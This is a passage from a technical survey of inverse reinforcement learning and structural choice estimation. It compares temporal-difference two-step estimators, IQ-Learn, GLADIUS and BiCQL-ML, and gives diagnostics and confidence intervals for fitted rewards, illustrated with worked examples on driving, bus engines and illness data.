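| Method | Total error | Total error with correction | Seconds per data set | Seconds with correction |
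|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear temporal-difference | 0.090 | 0.105 | 0.33 | 3.7 |
| Repeated regression with random forests | 0.067 | 0.097 | 45 | 77 |
| Euler-equation method | 0.068 | – | 0.99 | – |
| Frequency counts | 1.109 | – | 0.94 | – |

Both new methods work well here. Without the correction, the average estimate of every weight is within 0.04 of its true value, and the true weights range from −1 to 1.5. The linear method was helped by basis functions that included the products of variables in the firms' true profit function.

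The more than tenfold improvement over frequency counts is less impressive than it looks, because the comparison uses a very crude version of the older method. To avoid empty cells, the experimenters merged two variables into one indicator that equals 1 only when both are high, although the variables have opposite effects on profit, with true weights of 1 and −1. Errors in those two weights account for 69% of the frequency-count method's total error. The experimenters tried other groupings and found none better.

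The correction made the results worse because there was little bias to remove and splitting the data added noise. The correction may still be worthwhile when the first step is less accurate, but this simulation provides no evidence of that.

A second simulation has five firms competing in each market, so a firm's future depends on what its rivals do. As with driver A and the other cars, the recorded next states already reflect everyone's reactions, and the analyst doesn't need to model them separately. Adusumilli and Eckardt used the linear method with three sets of basis functions, which were polynomials of increasing order. The true weight on the number of competitors is 1. These are the average estimates:

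| Basis functions | 1,000 markets | 3,000 markets |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order polynomial | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Third-order polynomial | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Fourth-order polynomial | 0.51 | 0.82 |

The paper describes the method as fairly robust to this choice, which is true of every weight except the effect of competition. An analyst with 1,000 markets who chose the fourth-order polynomial would underestimate that effect by half on average. The paper's selection procedure would have avoided this. It estimates the coefficients on one part of the data and compares the squared temporal-difference errors on another, and it picked the second-order polynomial in all ten samples tried.

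### Whether the estimates can diverge

Kang argues that the linear method is not guaranteed to converge in general. The problem arises with *off-policy* data, where the recorded states differ from those the policy being evaluated would visit.

Kang's example has two states and one action. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. There are no rewards, so the true value of both states is zero. With a single basis function, equal to 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, the estimated values are ω and 2ω, and the right answer is ω = 0. Suppose γ = 0.99, and the method adjusts ω after each transition by a small step times the temporal-difference error times the basis function:

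From state 1: 1 × (0.99 × 2ω − ω) = 0.98ω

From state 2: 2 × (0.99 × 2ω − 2ω) = −0.04ω

Transitions from state 1 push ω away from zero, because the estimate for state 2 is always twice as large. Transitions from state 2 weakly pull it back. If 99% of the data come from state 1, the average adjustment is 0.97ω. With a step size of 0.1, an initial ω of 1 grows to over 10,000 after 100 average updates. In the long run the process would spend all its time in state 2, and data with that distribution would shrink ω to zero. The estimates diverge whenever more than about 3.9% of the transitions start in state 1.

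Repeated regression can fail here too. With the same basis function and data, each round multiplies ω by 1.94, so 20 rounds multiply it by more than 500,000. Giving each state its own value prevents this, because the error then shrinks by 1% per round. Random forests can't diverge in this way either, because their predictions are averages of the numbers they were trained on.

To apply this to IRL, Kang rewrites the two methods in terms of anchor actions. The analyst then estimates the value of always taking the anchor, using only the transitions in which the expert took it. These data are off-policy. In the bus-engine problem, for example, most recorded replacements happen at high mileage, but a superintendent who replaced the engine every month would never see high mileage.

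The published estimator, from Adusumilli and Eckardt, works differently. Its recursions use transitions from every action and follow the expert's own next choice, with no anchor action. Adusumilli and Eckardt also assume that the recordings come from the long-run distribution of the expert's behaviour, so the next states and actions are distributed like the present ones. Kang proves that the linear updates are stable in this on-policy case. The published linear method also solves its equations directly, so it has no updates that could diverge. In the two-state example it returns the correct answer, ω = 0, even when 99% of the data come from state 1.

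The assumption about the long-run distribution matters more than Adusumilli and Eckardt suggest when they say that the accuracy of the estimated counts doesn't depend on it. In the two-state example, if 3.9% of the transitions start in state 1, the pushes and pulls cancel, and the equation becomes 0 × ω = 0. Near that point, a small sampling error could produce an enormous estimate. Their simulations drew the firms' starting states from the long-run distribution, so they couldn't reveal this problem.

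Longer recordings reduce the risk. If every recording started in state 1, recordings of at least 26 transitions would keep that state's share below 3.9%. The risk increases when an analyst uses transitions from other people. In the merge example, an analyst might want to use the other 248 drivers' transitions and average over driver A's estimated choices in each next state. Kang's warning would then apply in full, because the present states would come from the other drivers and the later choices from A.

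Kang's other criticism is that repeated regression, when it converges, reaches a *projected* solution, meaning the combination of the chosen functions that best fits its own updated forecasts. This needn't be the true count, or even the closest approximation to it. In the extreme case where the only basis function is a constant, the estimated count for every state and action is the feature's average divided by 1 − γ, so L and R look identical no matter how much data the analyst has.

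This criticism applies to the published methods, but Adusumilli and Eckardt allow for it. They prove that the linear method's error, before sampling noise, is at most 1/(1 − γ) times that of the best possible approximation. With γ = 0.95 that is a factor of 20, a weak guarantee if the set of basis functions is fixed. Their theory assumes the analyst adds basis functions as the data grow, so the best approximation's error shrinks toward zero and the bound shrinks with it. In practice, an analyst should check whether the weights change when the basis functions do, as they did in the simulation with competing firms.

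### When the two-step method is more precise

Adusumilli and Eckardt concede an advantage to full maximum likelihood when it estimates the reward and T together, but they point out that researchers hardly ever do this. Rust's nested method and the repeated two-step method normally take an estimated T as given, so errors in T add to the errors in the weights. These methods therefore lose their advantage as T gains parameters. If T has no parametric form, the errors in their weights no longer shrink at the rate 1/√n.

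The simulations don't show when a model-based estimator would be the better choice. In them, the next value of each of the five continuous variables was a fraction of its present value plus a constant and random noise. A model-based estimator that assumed this form would have been the natural comparison, but none was included. Adusumilli and Eckardt conjecture that no estimator can be more precise than theirs when T is unknown, but they don't prove it.

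Both steps treat everyone in the data as the same expert. If half the drivers are cautious and half are aggressive, the average policy describes neither group, and the counts predict later choices that neither group would make. To handle this, Adusumilli and Eckardt combine their estimator with an algorithm that alternates between estimating each person's probable type and refitting the weights for each type.

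According to econirl's *TD-CCP*, the documentation for a software implementation, an analyst needs known transitions only after fitting the weights, to calculate the policy that the reward implies or to predict behaviour under new conditions. Adusumilli and Eckardt recommend estimating the transitions separately at that stage, so that errors in T can't distort the weights.

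## Fitting rewards with neural networks

The two-step estimators still rely on an analyst to choose the reward's features. A neural network can take the whole state description and learn which combinations matter. If driver A minds a small gap only at high speed and behind a truck, the network can learn this without an analyst specifying the combination. But the likelihood is generally not concave in the network's weights. A flexible network can also represent any reward that potential shaping makes equivalent to the true one, so using one doesn't help determine which of these rewards is correct.

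The choice of method depends on whether the learner can run new trials in the environment or has only a log.

### Alternating policy and reward steps

A learner with access to the environment can estimate the gradient of the likelihood directly. For a reward R_θ(s, a) computed by a network with weights θ, the gradient of the discounted log-likelihood is

E_expert [Σ_t γ^t ∂R_θ(s_t, a_t)/∂θ] − E_model [Σ_t γ^t ∂R_θ(s_t, a_t)/∂θ]

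This is the causal-entropy gradient with the derivative of the network's output in place of a feature. The first average comes from the demonstrations, and the second from trial runs of the model's policy. Most of the computation goes into solving for the best policy again after every change to θ, as Rust's nested method does.

Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, avoid this by taking only one policy step for each reward step. Their algorithm, which first appeared in 2022, repeats four operations:

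1. Estimate the Q-function of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Replace the policy with one that chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q).
3. Draw one recorded trajectory from the demonstrations and generate one by running the new policy.
4. Add up the discounted derivatives of the reward along each trajectory, and move θ a small step in the direction of the difference.

In the three-state example, where the only feature is taking the reward in state B, suppose the recorded trajectory takes it and the generated one ends in state C. The discounted totals are 0.9 and 0, so a step size of 0.1 raises the weight by 0.09. The update from a single pair of trajectories is very noisy, but the noise averages out over many small steps.

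The policy can keep up with the changing reward because policy steps converge faster than reward steps. For a fixed reward, each policy step reduces the remaining error by a constant factor, so the policy stays close to optimal if the reward changes slowly. Zeng and colleagues prove that, apart from a term for errors in the estimated Q-function, a reward step size proportional to 1/√K makes the average squared gradient over K iterations shrink in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes about four times as many iterations.

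A gradient near zero means that small changes to θ no longer improve the objective, but with a neural network, a much better reward could still exist elsewhere. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the discounted objective is concave and the algorithm approaches the best weights. But according to Zeng and colleagues, the ordinary undiscounted likelihood is not concave for one group of buses in Rust's own data.

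The guarantee also covers less than the title suggests. One of its constants grows with the square root of the number of state-action pairs. That square root is about 79 for the merging model and has no limit for continuous states. Zeng and colleagues leave to future research the case where networks represent the Q-function and the policy.

Their evidence for large problems is experimental. Their method did better than other IRL and imitation methods in MuJoCo, a simulator of robot movement that was then a standard test bed. It also did better when they used the learned rewards to train new policies in altered environments. The second test is more informative about the reward, since a method can copy behaviour in the original environment without having learned what the expert wants.

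### Reading the reward off a Q-function

With only a log, the learner cannot generate the second trajectory. Zeng and co-authors' 2023 offline method generates it in a learned transition model. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid needing it by fitting the Q-function instead of the reward. Any Q-function at all implies a reward, because the soft Bellman equation rearranges to

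R_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ_s' T(s, a, s') V(s')

where V(s') is the log-sum-exp of the Q-values in s'. A network can therefore represent Q, its Boltzmann policy gives the predicted choices, and the analyst calculates the reward at the end. No step requires solving for the best policy.

The starting point is the expert's average reward minus (1 − γ) times the average value of the starting state. The second quantity measures how well the best policy could do under the same reward, so the difference is large when the expert looks close to optimal. Since discounted differences V(s) − γV(s') along a trajectory add up to the value of its first state, the analyst can replace the second quantity with the average of V(s) − γV(s') over the expert's transitions. The terms in γV(s') then cancel, and what remains is the average of Q(s, a) − V(s), which is log π_Q(s, a). With a penalty on large rewards,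 the offline method maximizes the average over the demonstrations of

log π_Q(s, a) − R_Q(s, a)²/(4α)

where a larger α means a weaker penalty.

The first term is the ordinary log-likelihood, so potential shaping doesn't change it. Kang points out that only the penalty depends on the level of the Q-values. Among rewards that explain the choices equally well, the penalty selects the one with the smallest average square.

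That reward need not resemble the true one. Suppose the expert in the three-state example follows the soft Bellman equation with a weight of 2, and the analyst has unlimited data, weights every recorded step equally and makes the penalty very weak. The fitted policy then matches the expert's, but the rewards don't:

| Reward | L | R | Take | Leave | Either action in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's own | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
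| Selected by the penalty | 0.24 | −0.66 | 0.45 | −1.55 | −0.30 |

The penalty grows with the square of the reward, so it spreads a reward of 2 across a positive reward for choosing L, a negative reward for choosing R, and a negative reward for leaving the feature in B. If L and R swapped destinations, the expert would choose L 26% of the time, but this reward predicts 68%. A stronger penalty would also distort the predicted choice probabilities, pulling them towards 50% in each state.

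Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they can't easily be reused elsewhere. They also report that the learned rewards for Hopper, the one-legged robot, have a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, and present this as a reason to use the method for IRL. The correlation is lower in the three-state example, at 0.55 across the recorded steps.

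The method has done much better at imitation. Given a single expert trajectory and access to the simulator, it scored 5,227 on a humanoid walking task, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 645 for the best of three competing methods. The learned reward could still be wrong, because the likelihood term alone is enough to copy the expert's choices.

### The double-sampling problem

An anchor action, whose reward the analyst knows, would fix the level properly. The Q-values should then satisfy the soft Bellman equation at the anchor, and a network can learn to satisfy it by minimizing the squared error. But the equation contains an average over next states, and a dataset with continuous states usually has only one next state for each state-action pair.

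Using the recorded next state gives the right error on average. Squaring it doesn't, because a random quantity's average square is the square of its average plus its variance:

E[(R + γV(s') − Q)²] = (R + γ E[V(s')] − Q)² + γ² Var[V(s')]

The first term on the right is the error the analyst wants to minimize. Adding transitions to the log does not remove the second term, which depends on the Q-values being fitted, so minimizing the sum gives a different answer from minimizing the first term alone. Researchers call this the *double-sampling problem* because two independent next states for the same state and action would solve it. With two such samples, the analyst could multiply their errors together instead of squaring one of them.

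In the earlier example, light braking has an immediate reward of −1. It leads to a smooth merge with probability 80%, where the next state is worth 10, or a hesitation with probability 20%, where the next state is worth 4. With γ = 0.99, the correct Q-value is 7.71, so the error is 1.19 after a smooth merge and −4.75 after a hesitation. These errors average zero, but their squares average 5.6, which is γ² times the variance of the next state's value, 5.76. A network can reduce this loss by assigning the two next states equal values, even though one is better.

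The effect on the rewards can be large. In the three-state example, suppose the anchors are L in A, leaving in B and one of the two actions in C, all with a known reward of zero. An analyst with unlimited data minimizes the negative log-likelihood plus the squared sampled error at the anchors. The estimated reward for taking the feature is 1.05 instead of 2, and the estimate for R is −0.83 instead of 0. The fit is also less accurate in B, where it predicts that the expert takes the feature 81% of the time instead of 88%, because this brings the values of B and C closer together.

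Using R as the anchor in A would remove the bias, because R always leads to C. An analyst with several plausible anchors should therefore prefer one with a predictable outcome.

Repeated regression, from the two-step method, also avoids the bias. It holds the next-state values fixed while fitting the current ones, so it can't reduce the variance by changing them. But it can diverge with flexible approximations, which is why it is worth looking for a single loss to minimize.

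### How GLADIUS removes the variance

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* introduces such a loss and an algorithm for minimizing it called GLADIUS. Enoch Kang, Hema Yoganarasimhan and Lalit Jain parametrize Q with one network and add a second network, ζ(s, a), that predicts the value of the next state. For each recorded transition, the loss for Q has two parts:

Likelihood: −log π_Q(s, a)

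Bellman error, only if a is the anchor: [R(s, a) + γV(s') − Q(s, a)]² − γ² [V(s') − ζ(s, a)]²

The likelihood determines the differences between the Q-values in each state, and the Bellman error determines their level. The Bellman error applies only to anchor actions because the reward R(s, a) is unknown for all other actions.

The subtraction works because the mean is the prediction of a random quantity with the smallest average squared error, and that error is the quantity's variance. In the braking example, the best ζ is 8.8. The average of [V(s') − ζ]² is then 5.76, and subtracting γ² times this from 5.6 leaves zero, as it should.

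Each iteration of GLADIUS has two steps:

1. Hold Q fixed and move the second network's predictions ζ(s, a) closer to V(s') for a batch of recorded transitions, including those with non-anchor actions.
2. Hold ζ fixed and adjust the first network to reduce the combined loss on another batch.

The final reward estimate is Q(s, a) − γζ(s, a). The second network, ζ, replaces a transition model and is much simpler, because it predicts one number for each state and action rather than a distribution over next states. If transitions are deterministic, the variance is zero and the analyst can replace ζ with the value of the recorded next state.

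Without a transition model, the analyst can also use the fitted reward to predict how the expert would respond to a change in incentives. They add the change, such as a subsidy for new engines, to the estimated rewards in the log, then run an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the modified log.

### When GLADIUS converges

The loss is not concave or convex in the network's weights, so the proof of convergence relies on a weaker property, the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*. It requires a positive constant c such that

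½ |gradient|² ≥ c × (current loss − lowest possible loss)

Wherever the loss is above its minimum, then, the gradient is not zero, and a gradient method can't get stuck at a poor solution.

To prove this, the developers assume that the first network can represent the true Q-function and that both networks can adjust their outputs at every recorded point independently. Very wide networks satisfy the second assumption with high probability. Under these and some technical conditions, the typical error in Q has two parts. The first shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of transitions. The second shrinks at best as T^(−1/4), where T is the number of iterations, so halving it takes at least 16 times as many iterations.

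The networks in the experiments don't always meet the flexibility assumption. They have two hidden layers of ten units each. In the largest test, with 101 state variables, that makes about 1,200 adjustable weights if each variable enters as one number. The training data contain roughly 80,000 distinct states with two actions each, and 1,200 weights can't set 160,000 outputs independently, so the flexibility assumption can't explain the good results in that test.

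A network flexible enough to meet the assumption could also cancel the correction. If every state-action pair occurs only once in the log, the second network can memorize the value of each recorded next state. The correction term [V(s') − ζ(s, a)]² would then be zero everywhere, leaving the biased loss. To be useful, ζ must average over similar states, which requires limiting the network's flexibility or stopping the training early. The developers' statistical guarantee depends on an argument based on early stopping, which limits how much any one transition can affect the result.

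### Tests on simulated bus engines

The main experiments use a version of Rust's bus-engine problem in which maintenance costs 1 per unit of mileage and a replacement costs 5. Mileage rises by 1 to 4 units a month with equal probability, up to a maximum of 20, and γ is 0.95. Each trajectory covers 100 decisions. The table shows the average percentage error of the estimated rewards, weighted by how often each state and action occurs in the expert's data.

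| Method | Information about the problem | 50 trajectories | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust's nested method | Exact transitions and a linear reward | 3.62 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Offline maximum-likelihood IRL | Exact transitions and a linear reward | 3.62 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| GLADIUS | Neither | 3.44 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| SAmQ | Neither | 4.92 | 1.55 | Out of memory |
| IQ-Learn | Neither | 114 | 113 | 119 |
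| Behavioural cloning | Neither | 81 | 72 | 46 |

SAmQ groups similar states and fits their values by repeated regression. Behavioural cloning fits the expert's choice probabilities alone, so it uses only the first part of the GLADIUS loss.

GLADIUS clearly recovers the rewards in this problem. Surprisingly, it also beats two methods that are given the transitions and the correct form of the reward. Its developers attribute this to the data, most of which come from low mileages, where the network is very accurate. More likely, GLADIUS was given information that the other two lacked. Its estimates of the replacement reward are all within 0.3% of −5 in both detailed runs, which suggests that replacement was the anchor. Rust's method had to estimate the replacement cost.

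Replacements make up 43% of the held-out decisions in the detailed run with 1,000 trajectories. Leaving them out raises GLADIUS's error in that run from about 0.33% to 0.54%, compared with 1.17% for Rust's method. GLADIUS's error is still lower, but Rust's method overestimated both costs by about 1%, and knowing one exactly would probably have improved its estimate of the other.

IQ-Learn did worse than an estimate of zero reward everywhere, which would have an error of exactly 100%. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* attributes this to Q-values that may not satisfy the Bellman equation. A better explanation, from Kang's later lecture note, is that the Q-values automatically satisfy the equation for the reward they imply, but nothing in the method makes that reward the true one. The comparison therefore mostly shows the value of knowing an anchor's reward. Shifting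 IQ-Learn's Q-values to match the anchor before scoring would have made the test fairer.

The experiments don't test the variance correction much either. Replacing an engine always resets the mileage to 1, so if replacement is the anchor, the value of the next state is certain and there is no variance to remove. An anchor with a random outcome, like L in the three-state example, would test the correction properly.

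GLADIUS is least accurate where data are scarce. With 50 trajectories, the held-out data contain no case of maintenance at a mileage of 10. The network estimates the reward for maintenance there as −13.7, while the true reward is −10 and Rust's linear model estimates −9.65. These errors hardly affect the table because the expert almost never reaches that mileage, but they would matter to someone predicting what happens if new engines become unavailable.

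A harder version of the problem adds variables that have no effect on rewards or mileage, with nothing to mark them as irrelevant. With 1,000 trajectories, the error of GLADIUS rises from 1.2% with two such variables to 6.1% with 20 and 11.4% with 100. SAmQ has a slightly higher error with two (1.8%) and five (2.8%, against 2.5% for GLADIUS), but produced no results for larger numbers. This is good evidence that GLADIUS can ignore irrelevant information, but weaker evidence that it can recover complicated preferences, because the true reward is still linear in mileage plus a fixed cost.

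None of these comparisons includes Adusumilli and Eckardt's estimators, which are the most natural competitors because they also work from logged transitions without estimating T. The objection to them is theoretical. Kang's lecture note presents GLADIUS as overcoming the limitations of earlier methods in both economics and machine learning, but Kang helped develop the method. A direct comparison on a problem with random anchor outcomes would be more convincing.

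The developers also tested imitation on three small control tasks. Behavioural cloning did about as well as GLADIUS. On a simulated lunar lander with 15 expert trajectories, for example, the two methods scored 107% and 106% of the expert's average, and individual episodes varied by about 10 points. The developers expected this, since copying an expert in an unchanged environment requires only the likelihood.

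### Using conservative Q-learning

GLADIUS needs an anchor action, and its loss for Q uses the recorded next state only when the expert takes that action. *BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) proposes a method that has no anchor and uses every logged transition. It adapts *conservative Q-learning*, an offline reinforcement learning method that lowers the Q-values of actions missing from the data to avoid overestimating them.

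BiCQL-ML alternates between a Q-network and a reward network. With the reward fixed, it adjusts Q to reduce

½ [Q(s, a) − R_θ(s, a) − γV(s')]² + α [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

where a delayed copy of the Q-network supplies V(s'). The recorded next states take the place of a transition model. Because the delayed copy stays fixed during each update, the method avoids the double-sampling bias in the same way as repeated regression, though it could also diverge in the same way.

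The second term is the conservative penalty, and α here sets its strength. Since V(s) − Q(s, a) equals −log π_Q(s, a), the penalty is also the negative log-likelihood of the logged actions. So if the log contained 12 trajectories from driver A and 248 from other drivers, the penalty would favour everyone's choices equally.

Park originally planned for the reward step to increase the likelihood of the expert's actions. But with Q fixed, that likelihood doesn't depend on the reward network, so its gradient is zero. Park instead trains the reward network to predict Q(s, a) − γV(s') on the expert's transitions, which is the same reward that IQ-Learn computes from its Q-function. This step doesn't favor the expert's actions over anyone else's, so in a log that mixes A's driving with other people's, the fitted reward would explain average driving rather than A's.

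Nothing in the algorithm fixes the overall level of the reward. Suppose γ = 0.99 and every Q-value is 1 too high. The reward step then makes every reward 0.01 too high, and the next round of Q-learning makes every Q-value 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 too high again. The error never shrinks, so the final level depends on the networks' random starting weights. Park proves that the algorithm converges to a unique answer, but the proof assumes that each round brings any two starting points closer together, and this example violates that assumption.

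A constant error of this kind is harmless in endless tasks but not in Hopper, where episodes can end early. The updates can also fail to remove shifts that vary from state to state, which would mislead an analyst even in an endless task.

Park tested BiCQL-ML on four MuJoCo robots, with 1 or 10 expert trajectories. He compared it with behavioural cloning, ValueDICE (which matches how often the expert takes each action in each state) and DAC, an adversarial method. With one trajectory, BiCQL-ML did best on three of the four robots, and ValueDICE did slightly better on HalfCheetah. With ten, BiCQL-ML matched or beat the other methods on all four. Park presents these results as learning curves without a table of final scores, and doesn't compare BiCQL-ML with IQ-Learn, offline maximum-likelihood IRL or GLADIUS.

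The scores measure how well a new policy performs after training on the learned reward, which is a better test than checking whether the Q-network copies the expert. But the new policy learns in the same environment as the expert, where rewards that differ only by potential shaping lead to the same behaviour. Park also trains the new policy by trial and error in the simulator, so an analyst with only a freeway log could fit a reward with BiCQL-ML but couldn't repeat this test.

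## Checking a fitted reward before using it

An analyst with only a log can't test a new policy on the freeway, but most checks of a fitted reward need only the log. The quickest checks should come first, because if one fails, the later results are meaningless. For example, if the optimizer stopped before changing a weight from its starting value, the size of that weight is no evidence about driver A.

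### Compare the fit with random choice and with a classifier

A log-likelihood means little without something to compare it with. Choosing actions at random provides a lower benchmark. A classifier trained to predict the action from the state, using no reward and no forecast of the future, provides an upper one. In a small problem, the classifier can be a table of how often the expert took each action in each state.

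Suppose the expert in the three-state example follows the soft Bellman equation with a weight of 2. In 1,000 recordings she makes 2,000 choices, and the models score as follows:

| Model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Random choice | −1,386 |
| Q-averaging, one weight | −1,084 |
| Soft Bellman equation, one weight | −1,077 |
| Action frequencies in each state | −1,077 |

If the score is close to that of random choice, either the optimizer has barely moved or the reward explains very little. If the score is well below the classifier's, the reward model lacks something systematic, such as a feature, the right rule for later choices or the expert's actual beliefs.

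Q-averaging falls short of the classifier by 7. The frequency table has just two more parameters, and if Q-averaging were correct, a gap this large would arise about once in 1,000 samples. The gap therefore matters even though it is small compared with Q-averaging's gain of 302 over random choice. With 100 recordings, the gap would be about 0.7, too small to notice.

Matching the classifier doesn't prove that the reward is right, since the log-probability reward always matches it.

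### Score demonstrations left out of the fit

A flexible model can score well on the recordings it was fitted to by memorizing them. Suppose an expert picks among five actions at random, and the log contains one visit to each state. A model that gives the recorded action a probability of 1/3 and each of the others 1/6 seems to beat random choice, which gives every action 1/5. On new recordings from the same expert, the geometric mean of its probabilities for the chosen actions is 19%, slightly worse than random.

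The analyst should hold out whole demonstrations for testing, not individual actions. At ten video frames per second, neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the test data into the training data. With 12 drivers, the analyst can fit the model to 11 and test it on the twelfth, leaving out each driver in turn. In a two-step method, the first step must leave out the same driver. If the model scores much worse on one driver than on the rest, that driver may have different preferences.

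Rawat and Rust report that the 2008 maximum entropy model of Pittsburgh taxi drivers correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a held-out sample. But new recordings from the same roads can't distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping.

### Restart from different weights

The next check is to run the fit several times from widely scattered starting weights and compare the final log-likelihoods. If these differ, some runs stopped early or reached a local optimum. If the log-likelihoods match but the weights vary between runs, the data can't separate the effects of the features whose weights vary.

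In a plot of each weight's final value against its starting value, the weights that never moved lie on the diagonal. The blue weight in the grid without slipping would probably have appeared there.

Weights that grow without limit are harder to spot because they grow slowly. In the example where the expert chooses L all 100 times, taking ten times as many gradient steps eventually adds only about 3.2 to the weight, and the log-likelihood hardly changes. The analyst can find these weights by running the fit ten times longer and checking which ones are still moving.

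The weights inside a neural network aren't comparable between runs, so the analyst should compare the rewards that the network assigns to recorded states and actions. All the runs need the same anchor, because otherwise their rewards may differ only by potential shaping.

### Count features among actions taken and not taken

A simple table often explains why a weight misbehaved. Suppose a log contains 1,000 of driver A's decisions, each among five actions, and a truck is merging in 50 of them:

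| Feature | Among 1,000 actions taken | Among 4,000 not taken | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding speed or accelerating | 700 | 2,300 | A finite weight |
| Accelerating while a truck merges | 0 | 100 | The weight may fall without limit |
| A truck is merging | 50 | 200 | No effect on A's choices |
| Driving on the shoulder | 0 | 0 | The weight stays at its starting value |

The third feature has no effect because it is the same for every action, and A can't change the type of vehicle. econirl's *AIRL-Het*, the documentation for a version of adversarial IRL, warns that features of the state alone always cancel. This doesn't always hold in a sequential problem, because an action can change the next state. In the three-state example, being in B is a feature of the state alone, but it affects the value of L because L leads to B.

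The analyst should therefore make a second table from the discounted feature counts. The analyst may also want to count how often each action occurs in the log, because the data can't support feature counts for an action nobody took.

### Vary β, γ and the anchor

Refitting with the inverse temperature β multiplied by ten should divide every weight by ten and leave the predicted probabilities unchanged. If the probabilities change, the fitting procedure is at fault, perhaps because its step size or penalty suits only one scale. The exception is when an anchor with a known, nonzero reward fixes the units, because changing β then changes the other rewards relative to the anchor.

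The discount factor γ can matter a great deal for the rewards and very little for the predictions. Van der Laan and colleagues reanalysed 731 illness episodes from a 1987 US survey, in which employed people decided each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. The anchor was working without seeing a doctor, with a reward of zero. The table shows estimated rewards at the start of an illness, and the predicted effect of ruling out doctor visits for the first three days:

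| Estimate | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying home without a visit | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Reward for staying home with a visit | −1.56 | −1.09 | −0.40 |
| Change in discounted number of visits | −0.225 | −0.225 | −0.232 |

The reward for staying home without a visit is nearly five times as large at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.90, where its confidence interval includes zero. The predicted number of visits barely changes. An analyst could therefore use this model to forecast visits without settling on a value of γ, but couldn't tell how much people like staying home.

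The anchor needs the same treatment. If a reward changes sign under another plausible anchor, its sign is an assumption and not a finding.

### Compute a policy and test it where that is safe

A reward can explain the recorded choices and still imply behaviour that the expert would never show. Solving for the policy that the reward implies and running it in a simulator or on a closed track can reveal such behaviour. Warning signs include feature totals far from the expert's, endless loops and long stays in states that the log doesn't contain. In the slippery grid, this check might have shown a policy steering into the blue cells.

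The test is more demanding in an altered environment. Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged robot that lost the use of two legs. A policy from generative adversarial imitation learning failed completely, but the robot learned to crawl using the reward from adversarial IRL.

If no trial is safe, the analyst can estimate the policy's value from the log by giving more weight to the recorded actions that the policy would have chosen. This works only if the recorded drivers sometimes acted as the policy would.

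### Confidence intervals

Ordinary standard errors, computed from the curvature of the log-likelihood, treat the discounted feature counts as known. If the analyst estimated the counts, these standard errors understate the true uncertainty.

Suppose a log contains 12 of A's decisions in one state. She brakes lightly in 10 of them and holds her speed in 2, and driver B merges smoothly after 8 of the 10. As before, the next state is worth 10 after a smooth merge and 4 after a hesitation, holding speed has a Q-value of 6, and γ is 0.99. The estimated reward for braking is then −1.1.

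The ordinary standard error, about 0.77, reflects only the randomness in A's choices. But the estimated chance of a smooth merge also has a standard error, of 13 percentage points, which adds an error of about 0.75 to the reward. The combined standard error is about 1.08, so a 95% interval based on the ordinary standard error would contain the true reward only about 84% of the time.

For methods that run quickly, the analyst can resample whole demonstrations at random, repeat every step of the fit and see how much the answers vary. With slow or flexible methods, van der Laan and colleagues offer an alternative that corrects the estimate for errors in the first step. It uses the logarithm of the expert's estimated policy π̂ as the reward. To estimate the value of some other policy π, it adds up three averages:

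1. V̂(s_0), the estimated value of π, over the starting states
2. w(s) [π(s, a)/π̂(s, a) − 1], over the recorded transitions
3. w(s) [π(s, a)/π̂(s, a)] [log π̂(s, a) + γV̂(s') − Q̂(s, a)], over the recorded transitions

The weight w(s) is the discounted frequency with which π would visit state s, relative to how often s appears in the log. The second average corrects errors in the estimated policy, and the third uses the temporal-difference error to correct errors in the estimated values.

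A problem with a single decision illustrates the second correction. Suppose A brakes 80% of the time, but the classifier estimates 70%. Under the log-probability reward, the true value of always braking is log 0.8 = −0.223, and the uncorrected estimate is log 0.7 = −0.357. The correction is 0.8 × (1/0.7 − 1) − 0.2 = 0.143. The corrected estimate is −0.214, which removes more than 90% of the error.

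The same approach covers the value of a policy that the expert would choose after losing some options, policy values under an anchored reward, and the weights that best approximate an anchored reward as a sum of features. Van der Laan and colleagues tested the first two kinds of estimate in simulations with two continuous state variables and four actions, repeating each 300 times:

| Quantity | Trajectories | Bias without correction | Bias with correction | Coverage of 95% intervals |
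|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a fixed policy | 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 93.7% |
| Value of a fixed policy | 5,000 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 91.3% |
| Value of a fixed policy | 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 97.0% |
| Value after losing options | 2,500 | 0.115 | −0.028 | 90.0% |
| Value after losing options | 5,000 | 0.083 | −0.013 | 91.3% |
| Value after losing options | 10,000 | 0.064 | −0.009 | 94.3% |

The correction clearly works with 10,000 trajectories. With 2,500, it barely reduces the typical error for the fixed policy (from 0.120 to 0.118), and the intervals for the second quantity are somewhat too narrow. Both samples are far larger than the 12 demonstrations in the freeway test.

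In the illness data with γ = 0.95, ruling out early doctor visits raises the estimated value by 0.38, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.47. The calculation leaves out the preference shocks, such as a particular reason to see a doctor on a given day, so the increase doesn't mean that patients would benefit. In state B of the three-state example, removing the option to leave raises the average reward from 1.76 to 2. With the shocks included, the value falls from 2.13 to 2, because an expert who chooses well can't gain from losing an option.

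The intervals also assume the model is correct, so they don't account for a wrong γ, a wrong anchor or an expert with mistaken beliefs. The theory requires every action to have some minimum probability in every state.

### When the environment changes

Cao and colleagues connect the need for the right reward to a 1976 argument by the economist Robert Lucas. People's decision rules depend on their circumstances, so a rule estimated under one government policy may not hold under another. Predicting how people will respond to a new policy requires knowing what they want.

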